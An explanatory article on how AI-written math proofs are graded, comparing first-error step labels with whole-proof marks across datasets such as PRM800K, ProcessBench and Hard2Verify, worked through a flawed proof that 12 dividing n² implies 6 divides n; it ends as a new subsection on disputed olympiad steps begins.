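# Marking the first wrong step or marking the whole proof: two ways to judge AI mathematical reasoning

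## Two judgements on the same proof

A mathematical proof is a written argument that a statement must be true. Each step should follow from the assumptions, known results or earlier steps. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write proofs in the ordinary prose of textbooks and competition papers, and somebody has to decide whether those proofs are correct.

A person or another model grading such a proof can check the steps in order and name the first one that fails. Alternatively, the grader can judge the whole proof, giving either a yes-or-no verdict or a mark, commonly out of 7 as in the big olympiads. Researchers use both methods to compare and train models. The two judgements give different information, as a flawed six-line proof can show.

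### Why the final answer is not enough

An easy way to grade a model in mathematics is to check only its final answer. If the problem asks for a number, a program compares the model's number with the known one, and nobody reads the working. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, give two reasons why this does not work for proofs. First, many proof problems have no single answer to compare. A task such as "prove that 6 divides n" already states the conclusion, so every attempt ends with it, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Second, when a proof problem does ask for an answer, a solver can reach the right one through bad reasoning.

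Solutions that reach the correct final answer often contain an erroneous step, and more often on harder problems. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), experts with doctoral-level mathematics read model-written solutions that had reached the correct final answer. They found an erroneous step in 3.5% of solutions to grade-school problems, 18.8% of those to problems from the competition dataset MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% of those in two olympiad-level collections. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the solutions came from open-source models that newer ones have long overtaken, and the team discarded about 30% of all solutions when the experts could not agree on them.

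Stronger models still reach right answers through faulty reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with the right final answer, 24 (about one in six) contained a genuine error in the reasoning. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of AI models examined solutions to the 2026 AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers. In solutions with the right final answer, the panel flagged an average of 0.99 defects per solution, of which it rated 0.17 fatal.

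Taking a fixed percentage off every model's score would not correct for the problem either. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 did about equally well on answers alone, but requiring a valid proof as well as a correct answer lowered Gemini's accuracy by only 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

### Locations, verdicts and marks

A *step* is a numbered piece of a written solution that receives its own label, and a *step label* judges that piece alone, for example as correct or incorrect. A step can contain several logical moves. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FaithSieve* that a single step often makes a substitution, introduces a new fact and changes the goal. Labelling such a step incorrect does not identify which of those moves went wrong.

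The *first error* is the earliest step that a grader judges to fail under a stated rule. Wang and colleagues look for the earliest step that makes the proof mathematically unreliable. Other datasets use other rules, and the choice of rule can change which step is marked as the first error.

Write a proof as a sequence of steps s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. A grader who looks for the first error returns a location ℓ, which is either the word "correct" or a whole number from 1 to n:

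ℓ ∈ {correct, 1, 2, …, n}

Conventions for recording the first wrong step differ slightly, which can confuse readers of the data. Zheng and colleagues number steps from 0 and use −1 when there is no error, so a label of 2 in their dataset means the first error is in the third step.

A grader of the whole proof returns either a *verdict*, correct or incorrect, or a *whole-proof mark* m on a fixed scale, for instance

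m ∈ {0, 1, 2, …, 7}

A mark strictly between the two ends is *partial credit*. Graders usually award it using a marking scheme, which lists what earns and loses points on a particular problem. Ma and colleagues print one for a polynomial problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. It gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for a counting argument, 2 for deducing that two neighbouring coefficients are zero and 2 for proving a lemma about roots. A solution with a flawed lemma cannot get more than 5 points.

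A grader that marks the first wrong step in a proof has also, by its own rule, judged the proof incorrect. Wang and colleagues can therefore score an automated grader twice on the same outputs. Its *binary accuracy* is the share of proofs it correctly sorts into valid and invalid, and its *exact accuracy* also requires the right step number for the invalid ones. But a verdict on the whole proof doesn't locate the first error. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) write in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that without an easily checked answer, judging a solution "is equivalent to identifying its first mistake". This is a little too strong, because a grader can fail a proof after finding one fatal mistake anywhere in it, but must also clear every earlier step to know that the mistake is the first.

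Neither the location of the first wrong step nor the mark for the whole proof implies the other, so researchers who need both have to collect both. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) does something close to this by having its grading model judge whether a proof is fully correct, partially correct or incorrect, and separately give the index of the earliest step with an error or an unjustified leap.

### A flawed proof of a true theorem

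Here is the proof. The claim is that if 12 divides n², where n is a whole number, then 6 divides n. ("12 divides n²" means that n² is a multiple of 12.)

1. It suffices to show that 12 divides n.
2. 12 divides n², so 4 and 3 divide n².
3. 3 is prime, so 3 divides n.
4. 4 divides n², so 4 divides n.
5. 4 and 3 are coprime, so 12 divides n.
6. Hence 6 divides n.

Step 4 is false. If n = 6, then n² = 36, which is a multiple of 12, so the theorem's assumption holds, but 4 divides 36 and does not divide 6. The inference looks like the one in step 3, which is sound because 3 is prime. A prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors, so if 3 divides n × n, it divides n. But 4 is 2 × 2, and each factor in n × n may contain only one 2. Students make the same mistake with other numbers. University of Toronto's *Week 4* (2014), a set of course notes, uses n = 4 to refute the claim that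 8 divides n whenever 8 divides n².

Step 5 is a valid inference because 4 and 3 have no common factor beyond 1, so if both divide n, then 12 does too. But its conclusion is false for n = 6, because it relies on step 4. Step 6 is also valid, and its conclusion is true. The error in step 4 is therefore *load-bearing*, meaning that the argument depends on the false claim to reach its last line and does not prove its conclusion unless the error is repaired.

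The theorem is true, and one can repair the proof by keeping the 12 in the assumption, changing it to 6 everywhere else, and changing 4 to 2. Step 2 then shows that 2 and 3 divide n². Step 4 becomes "2 divides n², so 2 divides n", which is sound because 2 is prime. Step 5 shows that 6 divides n, since 2 and 3 are coprime. Steps 1 and 6 now only restate the goal, so one could delete them.

Step 1 is logically valid, since any multiple of 12 is a multiple of 6, but it commits the proof to an impossible goal, because 12 does not divide 6. Whether that makes step 1 the first error depends on the grader's rule. If the rule is to mark the first false claim, the first error is step 4.

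Since the theorem is true, a computer-checked proof of it would not show whether this proof is correct. Lean, a language in which a program can verify proofs, checks only the formal statement that someone submits to it. Wang and colleagues point out that if a text argues from a to b and then from b to c, a capable prover may prove directly that a implies c without checking the faulty steps in between. Given "12 divides n² implies 6 divides n", the prover would find its own proof and report success.

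### What a reader learns from each

A reader who has only the location, 4, knows where to look and that the grader accepted steps 1 to 3, but not whether steps 5 and 6 are correct. This omission is deliberate. Zheng and colleagues explain that the correctness of later steps becomes debatable once a premise is wrong. If a solver finds x = 2 where x should be 3 and then does faultless algebra with the 2, one can defend marking the algebra either correct or incorrect, and the same is true of step 5.

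A reader who knows only where the first error is also can't tell how serious it is. If steps 1 and 6 are removed, the remaining four lines become an attempted proof that 12 divides n whenever 12 divides n². The first error is still the same sentence, but this proof can't be repaired because the statement is false for n = 6, where 12 divides 36 but not 6. A grader who records only the location of the first error doesn't distinguish this proof from the original, which can be repaired.

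Now suppose the reader has only a mark. Imagine a marking scheme with 2 points for passing from 12 to its factors, 2 for showing that 3 divides n, 2 for showing that 2 divides n, and 1 for combining them. The proof loses only the 2 points for the factor 2 and scores 5 out of 7, provided the grader accepts step 5 as a valid use of a wrong result (a practice called *error carried forward*). The reader can tell from this score that most of an argument is present and that something substantial is missing, but not what is missing. A proof that handled 2 correctly and 3 incorrectly would also get a 5. A stricter grader might give this proof much less because there is a false claim at the centre of the argument.

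### Outcome labels are something else

In papers on training models, "outcome" labels are mostly checks of the final answer rather than marks for the whole proof. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compare outcome-based and process-based labels on grade-school problems. Their outcome-based label records whether the final answer matched the reference answer. Their process-based label records whether the steps so far are correct. To produce it, they asked people to identify the first major mistake, then counted every step before it as correct and that step and all later ones as incorrect.

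Their outcome label is also attached to every step, which is somewhat confusing. It is still an outcome label because it is based on the proof's last line. The divisibility proof ends with "6 divides n", as required, so comparing last lines would mark all six steps correct. If the first wrong step is step 4, their conversion marks the first three steps correct and the last three incorrect.

Lightman and colleagues, who released PRM800K, a large collection of human step labels, note that the usual method of checking only the final answer misgrades solutions that reach the correct answer by incorrect reasoning. They add that people could in principle supply outcome labels, and in one experiment they compare labels from final answers with labels from a large model's judgement of the solutions, calling both outcome supervision. The term can therefore cover labels made with or without reading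 the argument. A whole-proof mark, such as 5 out of 7, implies that a grader read the argument and judged the reasoning, however badly, whereas a matched answer is evidence about the reasoning only to the extent that good answers come from good arguments.

### Measuring agreement

Without an answer key, the usual test of a judgement is whether a second grader would make the same one. *Exact agreement* is the share of cases in which two graders give the same label. Suppose two graders look for the first wrong step in each of five proofs. One answers 4, 2, correct, 5, correct, and the other answers 4, 2, correct, 6, 3. They match on three of the five, so exact agreement is 0.6. The measure counts both disagreements equally, although the graders chose adjacent steps in the fourth proof and only one of them found an error in the fifth.

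It also gives credit for luck. Two graders who toss coins over "correct" and "incorrect" will agree half the time. *Chance-corrected agreement*, usually written κ (kappa), removes this share. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement that chance would produce,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than guessing. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a medical example. Two obstetricians sort 20 fetal heart recordings into normal and abnormal, and they agree on 17, so pₒ = 0.85. One calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%. If each had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52 of them. Kappa is then 0.33 / 0.48, or about 0.69.

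Vanbelle and colleagues define "chance" in three ways, which yield 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 on these data. The choice of definition matters more when one label dominates. If two graders each passed nine proofs in ten at random, they would agree on 82% of them, and an observed agreement of 0.85 would give a kappa of only 0.17.

For locations, correcting for chance has the opposite effect, because there are more ways to disagree. Yeadon and colleagues compared the physicists' labels with those from a separate debate between AI models. When both named a step, they picked the same one in 51.4% of cases. Uniform guessing would have matched in 15.1%, which gives a kappa of about 0.43. For a yes-or-no verdict, where random guessing would match 50% of the time, the same 51.4% agreement would give a kappa of 0.03.

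## How step labels are made

Before graders can label steps, a research team has to decide where each step begins and ends, what the graders should look for, and what happens when they disagree. Teams have made these choices differently, so "incorrect" means different things in different datasets.

Five collections of human labels cover most of the variety. Uesato and colleagues labelled solutions to grade-school word problems. Lightman and colleagues built PRM800K from solutions to competition problems in the MATH dataset, and Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench from solutions to problems ranging from grade school to olympiads. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses answers by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof. Wang and colleagues built ProofLoc from GPT-4o's proofs, with one dataset at olympiad level and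 another drawn from university textbooks.

| Team | Solutions labelled | Graders | Steps after the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | 1,560 | Screened annotators | Automatically incorrect |
| Lightman and colleagues | About 75,000 | Screened annotators | No label in the main phase |
| Zheng and colleagues | 3,400 | Experts with doctoral-level mathematics | No label |
| Pandit and colleagues | 200 | 52 annotators, 35 with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field | Each one judged |
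| Wang and colleagues | 550 | Doctoral students in mathematics | No label |

### Cutting the solution into steps

The easiest way to split a model's solution into numbered steps is by line breaks. Uesato and colleagues treated each line as a step and the last line as the final answer. This can go wrong even with short solutions. In one of their published examples, a grader marked a blank line before the final answer as the first error, although the researchers considered the solution correct.

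Lightman and colleagues trained the model that wrote the solutions to use line breaks more reliably. They showed it a few examples of the layout they wanted, collected its solutions to practice problems, kept those with the right final answer, and trained the base model on them for a single pass. This training was meant to teach the layout, not new mathematics.

Zheng and colleagues collected solutions from twelve existing models, which divided their text differently. Some broke it so often that a "step" was half a thought, while others packed several parts of the argument into one paragraph. The team therefore deleted all the line breaks and asked another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to insert new ones without changing the words. It still changed the content in under 0.5% of solutions, and the team dropped any solution whose final answer had changed. This check would miss a change to the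 working that left the answer the same, but at that rate such changes can't matter much.

For harder proofs, researchers usually ask for numbered steps in the prompt. Pandit and colleagues had each model put tags around its steps, then discarded responses with only a few long, dense steps. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a numbered proof with a clear inference in every step.

None of this ensures that a step contains only one inference. Step 5 of the divisibility proof ("4 and 3 are coprime, so 12 divides n") claims both that 4 and 3 have no common factor and that their product divides n if each of them does. If a terser writer put steps 3 to 5 into one sentence, the proof would have four steps and the first error would be in step 3, but that label would cover two valid inferences as well as the false one.

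Splitting a proof into finer steps risks changing its errors. Wang and colleagues had a model split olympiad proofs into single moves for their automated grader, about 16 per proof on average, and told it not to repair any mistakes. Two experts checked 50 of the split proofs and concluded that the first error had survived intact in 43. In the other seven, a grader working from the split version could have been judging a slightly different proof. The team's human labels refer to the original, coarser steps.

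### What graders see and what they look for

Uesato and colleagues gave each grader the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked for the first step with a "major mistake", if any. A step qualified if it stated something incorrect or had to be undone to reach the correct solution. They had originally asked graders to correct the step too, but that task was hard to explain precisely. Graders also tended to stay close to the reference solution even when the model had taken a different valid route, and there was no easy way to measure whether two corrections agreed.

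In PRM800K, a grader gives each step one of three labels. A positive step is correct, reasonable and easy to check, and it moves the solution forward. A neutral step, according to the labelling instructions, is also correct, reasonable and easy to check, but makes no progress. Any other step is negative. Elsewhere in their paper, Lightman and colleagues describe neutral a little differently, as a label for ambiguous cases such as a subtly misleading step or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. They included it so that they could decide later whether to count such steps as good or bad.

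A step can get a negative label in this scheme without being false. Under OpenAI's instructions for the main phase of the project, which the blog xlinker1 reproduces, a step earns the top rating only if a labeller can verify it in about 30 seconds. Labellers are supposed to mark down a step if they would need pencil and paper to check it. A correct but large leap could therefore get the same label as a miscalculation, and so could step 1 of the divisibility proof, which is a valid reduction to an impossible goal.

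The teams also differed in how much help they gave labellers. Lightman and colleagues supplied the correct final answer, because it sometimes helped labellers notice their own misunderstandings, but withheld the reference solution to avoid biasing them towards one route. Zheng and colleagues ended up supplying both. Their graders only had to find errors, not solve the problems, but even doctoral students hesitated when they were unsure how a solution should go, and their work became slower and worse. The difference is probably because Zheng and colleagues used harder problems. Graders of proofs may need a reference solution, since a final answer doesn't help someone check an argument that 6 divides n.

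Pandit and colleagues also supplied official solutions and reminded annotators that other approaches could be valid. Annotators for *AdvancedMathBench* may see an official solution as well as several models' assessments of the proof, including predictions of the first wrong step, and are told not to trust any of these by default. The assessments presumably save time, but a suggested location may bias a grader towards it, which would be awkward if the labels are later used to test similar models.

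As for what to look for, Zheng and colleagues listed four kinds of error:

- mathematical errors, such as a wrong calculation or a misapplied formula
- logical errors, such as an invalid deduction or an unwarranted assumption
- conceptual errors, where the solver misunderstands an idea or the problem
- completeness errors, where a necessary condition or justification is missing

They told graders to use their own expertise beyond this list. They thought errors were too hard to sort reliably by type, so they did not ask graders to record the type. For example, step 4 of the divisibility proof, "4 divides n², so 4 divides n", is an invalid deduction, but it also looks like a misunderstanding of what is special about primes.

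Pandit and colleagues give their graders the most demanding instructions. Whenever a proof uses a theorem, the grader must check that the theorem's assumptions hold and that the model has stated its conclusion correctly. If the model writes that a second case "follows by a similar argument", the grader must check whether it does. A missing case is harder to label because no written step contains the error. If the whole proof omits a case, graders mark its last step incorrect. If only an intermediate result omits one, they mark the step that states that result.

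Wang and colleagues gave a shorter instruction, to mark the earliest step that introduces a "material proof break". It leaves more to the grader's judgement, especially whether a gap is serious enough to count.

### From a grader's judgement to a dataset

Lightman and colleagues changed their procedure after a trial. In the first phase, labellers saw several possible next steps at each point and rated them all. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive one, and labellers could write their own step if all the candidates were bad. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made no progress. This phase produced only about 5% of the final data. In the second phase, the team generated whole solutions in advance, and a labeller rated the steps of each one in order, stopping at the first negative step.

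The team also chose which solutions to show labellers. It trained a process reward model (a model that scores each step) on the labels collected so far, then picked solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score. Such a solution must contain a mistake that the model failed to detect, so labelling it is more informative than labelling an obvious failure. The researchers repeated this over ten rounds. They collected 1,085,590 step labels in all and kept about 800,000 after removing quality-control items and solutions that labellers couldn't finish.

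This selection makes PRM800K a poor guide to how often models make mistakes. Only 13.2% of the solutions in the second phase ended correctly, because the team was looking for failures. Yet 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct, because labelling stops at the first wrong step, so a wrong solution contributes several correct steps and only one incorrect one.

Uesato and colleagues were also selective, labelling three solutions to each problem on which their model's most common answer was wrong. Graders had to mark only one step in each solution, and the labels for the other steps followed automatically, so 1,560 solutions gave 9,856 step labels. Zheng and colleagues balanced their sample between solutions with right and wrong final answers.

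Labelling every step of a difficult proof takes hours. Pandit and colleagues report an average of 90 minutes to grade a response and 63 minutes to review it, with the longest taking up to four hours. At those averages, the work on 200 responses took about 500 hours and produced 1,860 step labels. Graders could use the internet, Python, Mathematica and language models as aids.

### Checking graders and settling disputes

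Uesato and colleagues gave prospective annotators an entrance test, using solutions on which three of the researchers had unanimously agreed about the first major mistake. Candidates had to get at least three out of four right, and 21 of 91 were admitted. The team then had two people label the same solution for 20% of the training problems and removed everyone whose agreement with the others fell below 75%, which eliminated four of the 21 annotators and about a fifth of the data.

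Lightman and colleagues gave prospective labellers a 30-question test and admitted those who matched the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. For each question, the researchers marked the steps that a labeller could reasonably call incorrect, so more than one answer could be acceptable. They hid 10 to 20 more test problems in each later round and dropped labellers whose work got worse. Such tests keep the labels consistent with the researchers' judgement, which is useful only if that judgement is sound.

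When qualified graders chose different steps, Zheng and colleagues settled the label by vote. Three experts labelled each solution independently, and if they didn't all agree, the team added a fourth and then a fifth until three had given the same label. It discarded solutions on which no three of the five experts agreed, as well as the rare ones, under 1%, that had a wrong final answer but no error the experts could find. The remaining labels are probably quite reliable, but the procedure removes the solutions whose first error is most open to argument, so a grader's ProcessBench score measures its performance on the clearer cases.

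Wang and colleagues instead had annotators discuss any proof they disagreed about or found ambiguous. Together, the annotators reviewed the problem, the proof and the candidate locations for the first error, and considered how much later steps depended on the disputed claim. They assigned a label only after agreeing whether the claim was recoverable or was the first error that the proof never repaired. This keeps difficult proofs in the dataset, but the resulting labels aren't evidence that the annotators would have reached the same answer independently.

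Pandit and colleagues first labelled three responses by hand, compared notes with the graders and revised the instructions. They then put each response through an initial grading and three rounds of review to resolve disagreements.

In Yeadon and colleagues' study of physics solutions, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. When these labels conflicted with those from the AI debate, the researchers settled the dispute without seeing which label came from whom, so that its source would not influence them. They disclose that they inadvertently consulted an AI model, Fable 5, on about three disputed solutions. The researchers' decisions set the labels for 42 solutions, including 16 of the 24 that reached the right answer despite a real error, so the reference labels for those 24 depend heavily on their judgement.

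### Labels without human graders

Human labels are expensive, so many teams generate step labels by computer. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) describe a widely used approach, the Monte Carlo method. A model starts from a given step and writes several endings to the solution. If at least one reaches the correct final answer, the program labels the step correct. The label therefore measures whether the step can still lead to the right answer, which depends partly on the model writing the endings. When Yang and colleagues labelled the same 1,000 solutions with two models, only 79% of steps received the same label from both.

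For a proof, the method doesn't work without some further check, because every ending reaches the required conclusion and so every step would pass.

*LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from the proof checker Lean. It pairs steps written in ordinary language with Lean code and marks a step wrong when its code fails. The dataset contains 152,005 labels on 10,634 proofs, with no human annotation. Code can also fail for reasons unrelated to the mathematics. The team removed proofs whose first failure it attributed to the translation into Lean, but this attribution was unreliable. In a blind audit, 13 of 30 steps flagged as mathematical errors were sound. The audit disputed only 1 of 52 labels on correct proofs.

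### Why most graders stop at the first error

Zheng and colleagues stopped at the first error because it is ambiguous whether later steps count as correct. Step 5 of the divisibility proof, for example, follows from the steps before it, but the solver has not established its claim.

Lightman and colleagues also left the steps after the first mistake unlabeled to make their experiment easier to interpret. It compared training on step labels with training on one label per solution. For a correct solution, both kinds of label show that every step is fine. For an incorrect one, both show that there is a mistake, and the step labels also show where it is. Labeling later steps would have given training on step labels a further advantage, and it would have cost more.

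Uesato and colleagues avoid the ambiguity because each label describes the whole solution so far. Labelers therefore don't have to examine the steps after the first major mistake. Step 5 of the divisibility proof would be labeled "incorrect" in their data, but it would have no label in PRM800K's main phase.

Potato's *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)* describes a labelling tool in which, by default, the annotator clicks on the first incorrect step and the program marks all earlier steps correct. This is quick, but a "correct" label produced this way may mean only that the annotator noticed no problem before reaching the error.

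Stopping at the first error also leaves many later steps unexamined. In ProcessBench, incorrect solutions to olympiad-level problems average almost nine steps, and a large share of their first errors fall between the second and sixth steps. The labels don't record what the model did afterwards, including whether it made an unrelated mistake.

### Labelling the later steps

Pandit and colleagues label the later steps under a strict rule that a step is incorrect if it depends on an incorrect step, even if its own logic is sound. Their instructions give the example of a solver who writes 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8. Both steps are labeled incorrect, although 3 + 5 is 8. Under the alternative, error carried forward, the second step would be correct. The team rejected this alternative because competition graders give full points only when the entire solution is right.

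Under this rule, one mistake can lead graders to mark many steps incorrect. Of the 1,860 steps in the dataset, graders marked 780, or 42%, incorrect. That figure overstates how often the models reasoned badly, because it includes sound steps that rely on an earlier mistake as well as new mistakes.

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, keep the two apart. They first identify each step's premises, meaning the smallest set of earlier steps from which someone could verify it. In the divisibility proof, step 5 has steps 3 and 4 as premises, and step 4 has only step 2. They then use three labels:

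- *correct*, if the step is valid and all its premises are correct
- *native error*, if the step itself contains a mistake
- *accumulation error*, if the step is valid but at least one premise is incorrect

This method answers the objection that later steps have no clear status, and it preserves more information than either a strict rule or error carried forward. But it also requires judging which steps depend on which, and people may disagree about that too. Mukherjee and colleagues left both judgements to a model, o1-preview. Two of them checked about a tenth of the data and found problems with the error labels in 5 of 71 samples and with the premises in 4. The solutions were much easier than olympiad proofs, so it is uncertain how reliable the method is on long arguments with complicated dependencies.

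Yang and colleagues study models that reason at length and often fix their own mistakes. For these models, marking every step after the first error incorrect is wrong, since the model may fix the error a few lines later. The researchers instead use two rules. Under *error propagation*, a step that builds on an earlier error is incorrect. Under *error cessation*, a step is correct if it fixes the error or starts a new approach without mistakes. A language model applied these rules to label about 1.7 million training samples.

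The table below gives the labels for the divisibility proof under each practice, assuming the grader accepts step 1 and judges step 4 to be the first error.

| Practice | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Incorrect | Incorrect, automatically | Incorrect, automatically |
| Lightman and colleagues, main phase | Negative | No label | No label |
| Zheng and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | First error | No label | No label |
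| Pandit and colleagues | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Error carried forward | Incorrect | Correct | Correct |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Native error | Accumulation error | Accumulation error |
| Yang and colleagues | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |

Step 6 gets an unfavourable label under four of these practices, even though its conclusion, that 6 divides n, is true. The label depends on how the step supports that conclusion, and the only support it offers is the false claim that 12 divides n.

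Three rows of the table are all "incorrect", but they would differ if the false claim about 4 came third and the sound claim about 3 came fourth. The sound claim would then come after the first error without depending on it. Uesato and colleagues' conversion would mark it incorrect, while Pandit and colleagues' graders and Mukherjee and colleagues' method would mark it correct. Yang and colleagues' two rules don't clearly cover it, since it neither builds on the error nor corrects it.

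Now suppose that the original proof has reached step 5 and the model catches its mistake. It writes that 4 is not prime, but that 2 is prime and divides n², so 2 divides n. It then combines this with step 3 to conclude that 6 divides n. Both new steps are correct under Yang and colleagues' rules. They are also correct under Pandit and colleagues' rules, because they rest only on sound steps, but the response as a whole still fails because it contains an incorrect step. Zheng and colleagues' graders would still mark step 4 as the first error. That seems fair for a finished proof, because a reader should be able to rely on every line. But a retracted line does no harm in a model's working notes, and a label that ignores the retraction misses the most important fact, which is that the model corrected its error.

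## Why graders place the start of an error at different steps

Two graders can agree on all the mathematics in the divisibility proof and still mark different steps. Both may know that step 4 is false, that step 1 sets an impossible goal and that changing the number 4 to 2 would save the argument, but follow different rules about what counts as the first error. In other cases, graders disagree about the mathematics itself, and at least one of them is wrong. Either way, the data show only two different step numbers for one proof.

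### Four rules, one proof

Yeadon and colleagues ask for the earliest step that commits to a false claim about the problem, the relevant physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. In the divisibility proof, this is step 4, because step 1 is true.

The part about earlier reasoning can decide a label. In one of the grade-school solutions that Uesato and colleagues print, a man wants to sell 120 crates of bread and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18. The model writes 120 − 20 − 15 − 12 − 18, and on the next line turns this into 120 − 55 = 65. The subtraction is correct. But the four sales add up to 65, not 55, so the line is false as a restatement of the one before it, and a grader marked it as the first error. (The model then took 65 to be the number of crates sold, subtracted that from 120 and got the right answer, 55.)

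Yeadon and colleagues count a false statement as an error whatever its consequences, even if the solver later repairs it, never uses it, or gets a wrong answer because of some other mistake. They chose not to look for the step most responsible for the final answer because that would have required a second, less reliable judgement.

Uesato and colleagues' rule also covers steps that the solver would have to undo. One grader could therefore mark step 1, because anyone who sets out to prove that 12 divides n will have to abandon that goal. Another could reply that the goal is easy to ignore, since steps 2 and 3 are useful as they stand, and a solver who next showed that 2 divides n could conclude that 6 divides n without returning to step 1. These graders disagree about what "undoing" means. The question probably came up rarely in the original data, since solutions to grade-school problems are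 mostly calculations and seldom include a stated goal.

Under Wang and colleagues' rule, the first error is the earliest one that isn't recoverable. If the repair has to appear in the proof, the first error is step 4, since steps 5 and 6 assume it is true. If the reader may supply the repair, it takes a minute, and a generous grader could say that the proof has no error worth marking. The word "recoverable" allows that reading, though few mathematicians would be so generous to a proof whose central claim is false.

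Pandit and colleagues require each step to be sufficiently supported as well as correct. Step 4 fails this test, but a demanding reader might mark an earlier step as the first error. Step 3 uses Euclid's lemma, the rule about primes and products, without mentioning it, and step 1 gives no reason. Most readers would accept both steps, but a teacher marking exercises on Euclid's lemma might not accept step 3.

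Step 4 is the natural choice under all four rules, but a grader could also defend marking step 1, step 3 or no error at all.

A more recent policy for automated graders, in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), counts a gap as an error only if the rest of the proof depends on the step and a competent reader could not fill the gap by standard methods. It also exempts errors in optional remarks, whereas Yeadon and colleagues count a false aside even when nothing depends on it. Suppose a solver gives a sound proof that 6 divides n and then adds, "The same argument shows that 4 divides n." That remark is the first error under Yeadon and colleagues' rule, but the proof has no errors under the other policy.

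### Gaps and falsehoods

A single counterexample to a theorem shows that any proof of it must fail somewhere, but a bad proof of a true theorem cannot be caught this way. *Desperately seeking mathematical proof* (2009) asks how anyone knows that a purported proof of a true theorem is a proof. Sometimes a reader finds a false line, but often something is only missing. The essay accepts such omissions because a competent reader can fill most gaps as the writer intended. Other gaps are more serious. Gauss's first proof of the fundamental theorem of algebra, published in 1799, had gaps, and the essay counts only his later proofs, from 1816 and 1849, as sound.

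The following proof shows that 24 divides n³ − n for every odd number n.

1. n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1).
2. One of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3, so 3 divides the product.
3. n − 1 and n + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so 8 divides their product.
4. 3 and 8 are coprime, so 24 divides n³ − n.

Every line is true, but step 3 doesn't explain why the product is a multiple of 8 and not just of 4. The reason is that one of any two consecutive even numbers is a multiple of 4. Yeadon and colleagues would find no error, because they count an omitted derivation as an error only if the claim is false. Under Pandit and colleagues' rule, a grader who thinks the missing reason is the main point of the exercise would mark step 3 as the first error, but a grader who fills it in without noticing would mark the proof correct.

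One response is to put gaps and falsehoods in separate categories. A grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) distinguishes a "critical error", which breaks the chain of logic, from a "justification gap", where the conclusion may be correct but the argument for it is incomplete. Its example of a critical error is inferring A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D. (This fails for 5 > 4 and 3 > 0, since 5 − 3 is less than 4 − 0.) Step 3 above is at worst a justification gap.

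Some steps belong to both categories. Suppose the divisibility theorem instead assumes that 144 divides n² and concludes, correctly, that 12 divides n, and a solver again writes "4 divides n², so 4 divides n". Here 4 does divide n, because 16 divides n², but the solver's reason is as bad as before. A grader who looks at the step's conclusion finds a true claim with a poor justification, while one who takes "so" to invoke a general principle finds a false principle. The two graders could agree on all of this and still put the step in different categories.

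*Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) describes the philosopher Don Fallis's classification of gaps in proofs, which is based on what the writer did. In an *enthymematic* gap, the writer has worked through the details but omits them because the intended readers won't need them. In an *untraversed* gap, the writer never tried to check every step, and for a few accepted proofs nobody else has either. Fallis also describes a worse situation, in which the conclusion does not follow in the way the writer had in mind, as in step 4 of the divisibility proof. Step 3 in the proof about 24 could be either of the first two kinds, with identical wording. It is enthymematic if its writer knew the fact about multiples of 4, and untraversed if the writer had only tried a few values of n.

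Mathematicians tolerate gaps in published proofs partly because the proofs have been refereed. For *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, Andersen (2020) interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers and found that refereeing limits the number of certain intentional gaps that reach print. She judged the gaps that nobody had checked to be "quite innocent", though not necessarily few. There is less reason to trust a proof that a model has just written, because no referee has read it and a phrase such as "by a similar argument" is weak evidence that the model worked the argument out. Pandit and colleagues therefore seem right to insist that graders check such phrases, even though this holds the model to a stricter standard than many journal articles meet.

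The acceptable size of a gap also depends on the reader. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) points out that a large gap can make a good proof look refuted, and that the proof may actually fail if neither the reader nor the author can fill it. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) adds that standards change over time. A modern referee would reject many proofs that eighteenth- and nineteenth-century mathematicians accepted, because they only convey an idea. It also attributes disagreements about proofs to differences in competence and plain mistakes, and notes that a student will often not press an objection against someone senior. Such deference is a risk for any dataset whose graders settle disputes by discussion, since a confident grader may persuade the others without being right. The risk was probably small for Wang and colleagues, whose annotators were all doctoral students.

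### Two disputed steps from the olympiads

Pandit and colleagues describe two steps that their human annotators rejected and an automated grader, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, accepted. These examples show what disputes about justification are like on hard problems, but not how often people disagree with each other, because both disagreements are between people and a model.

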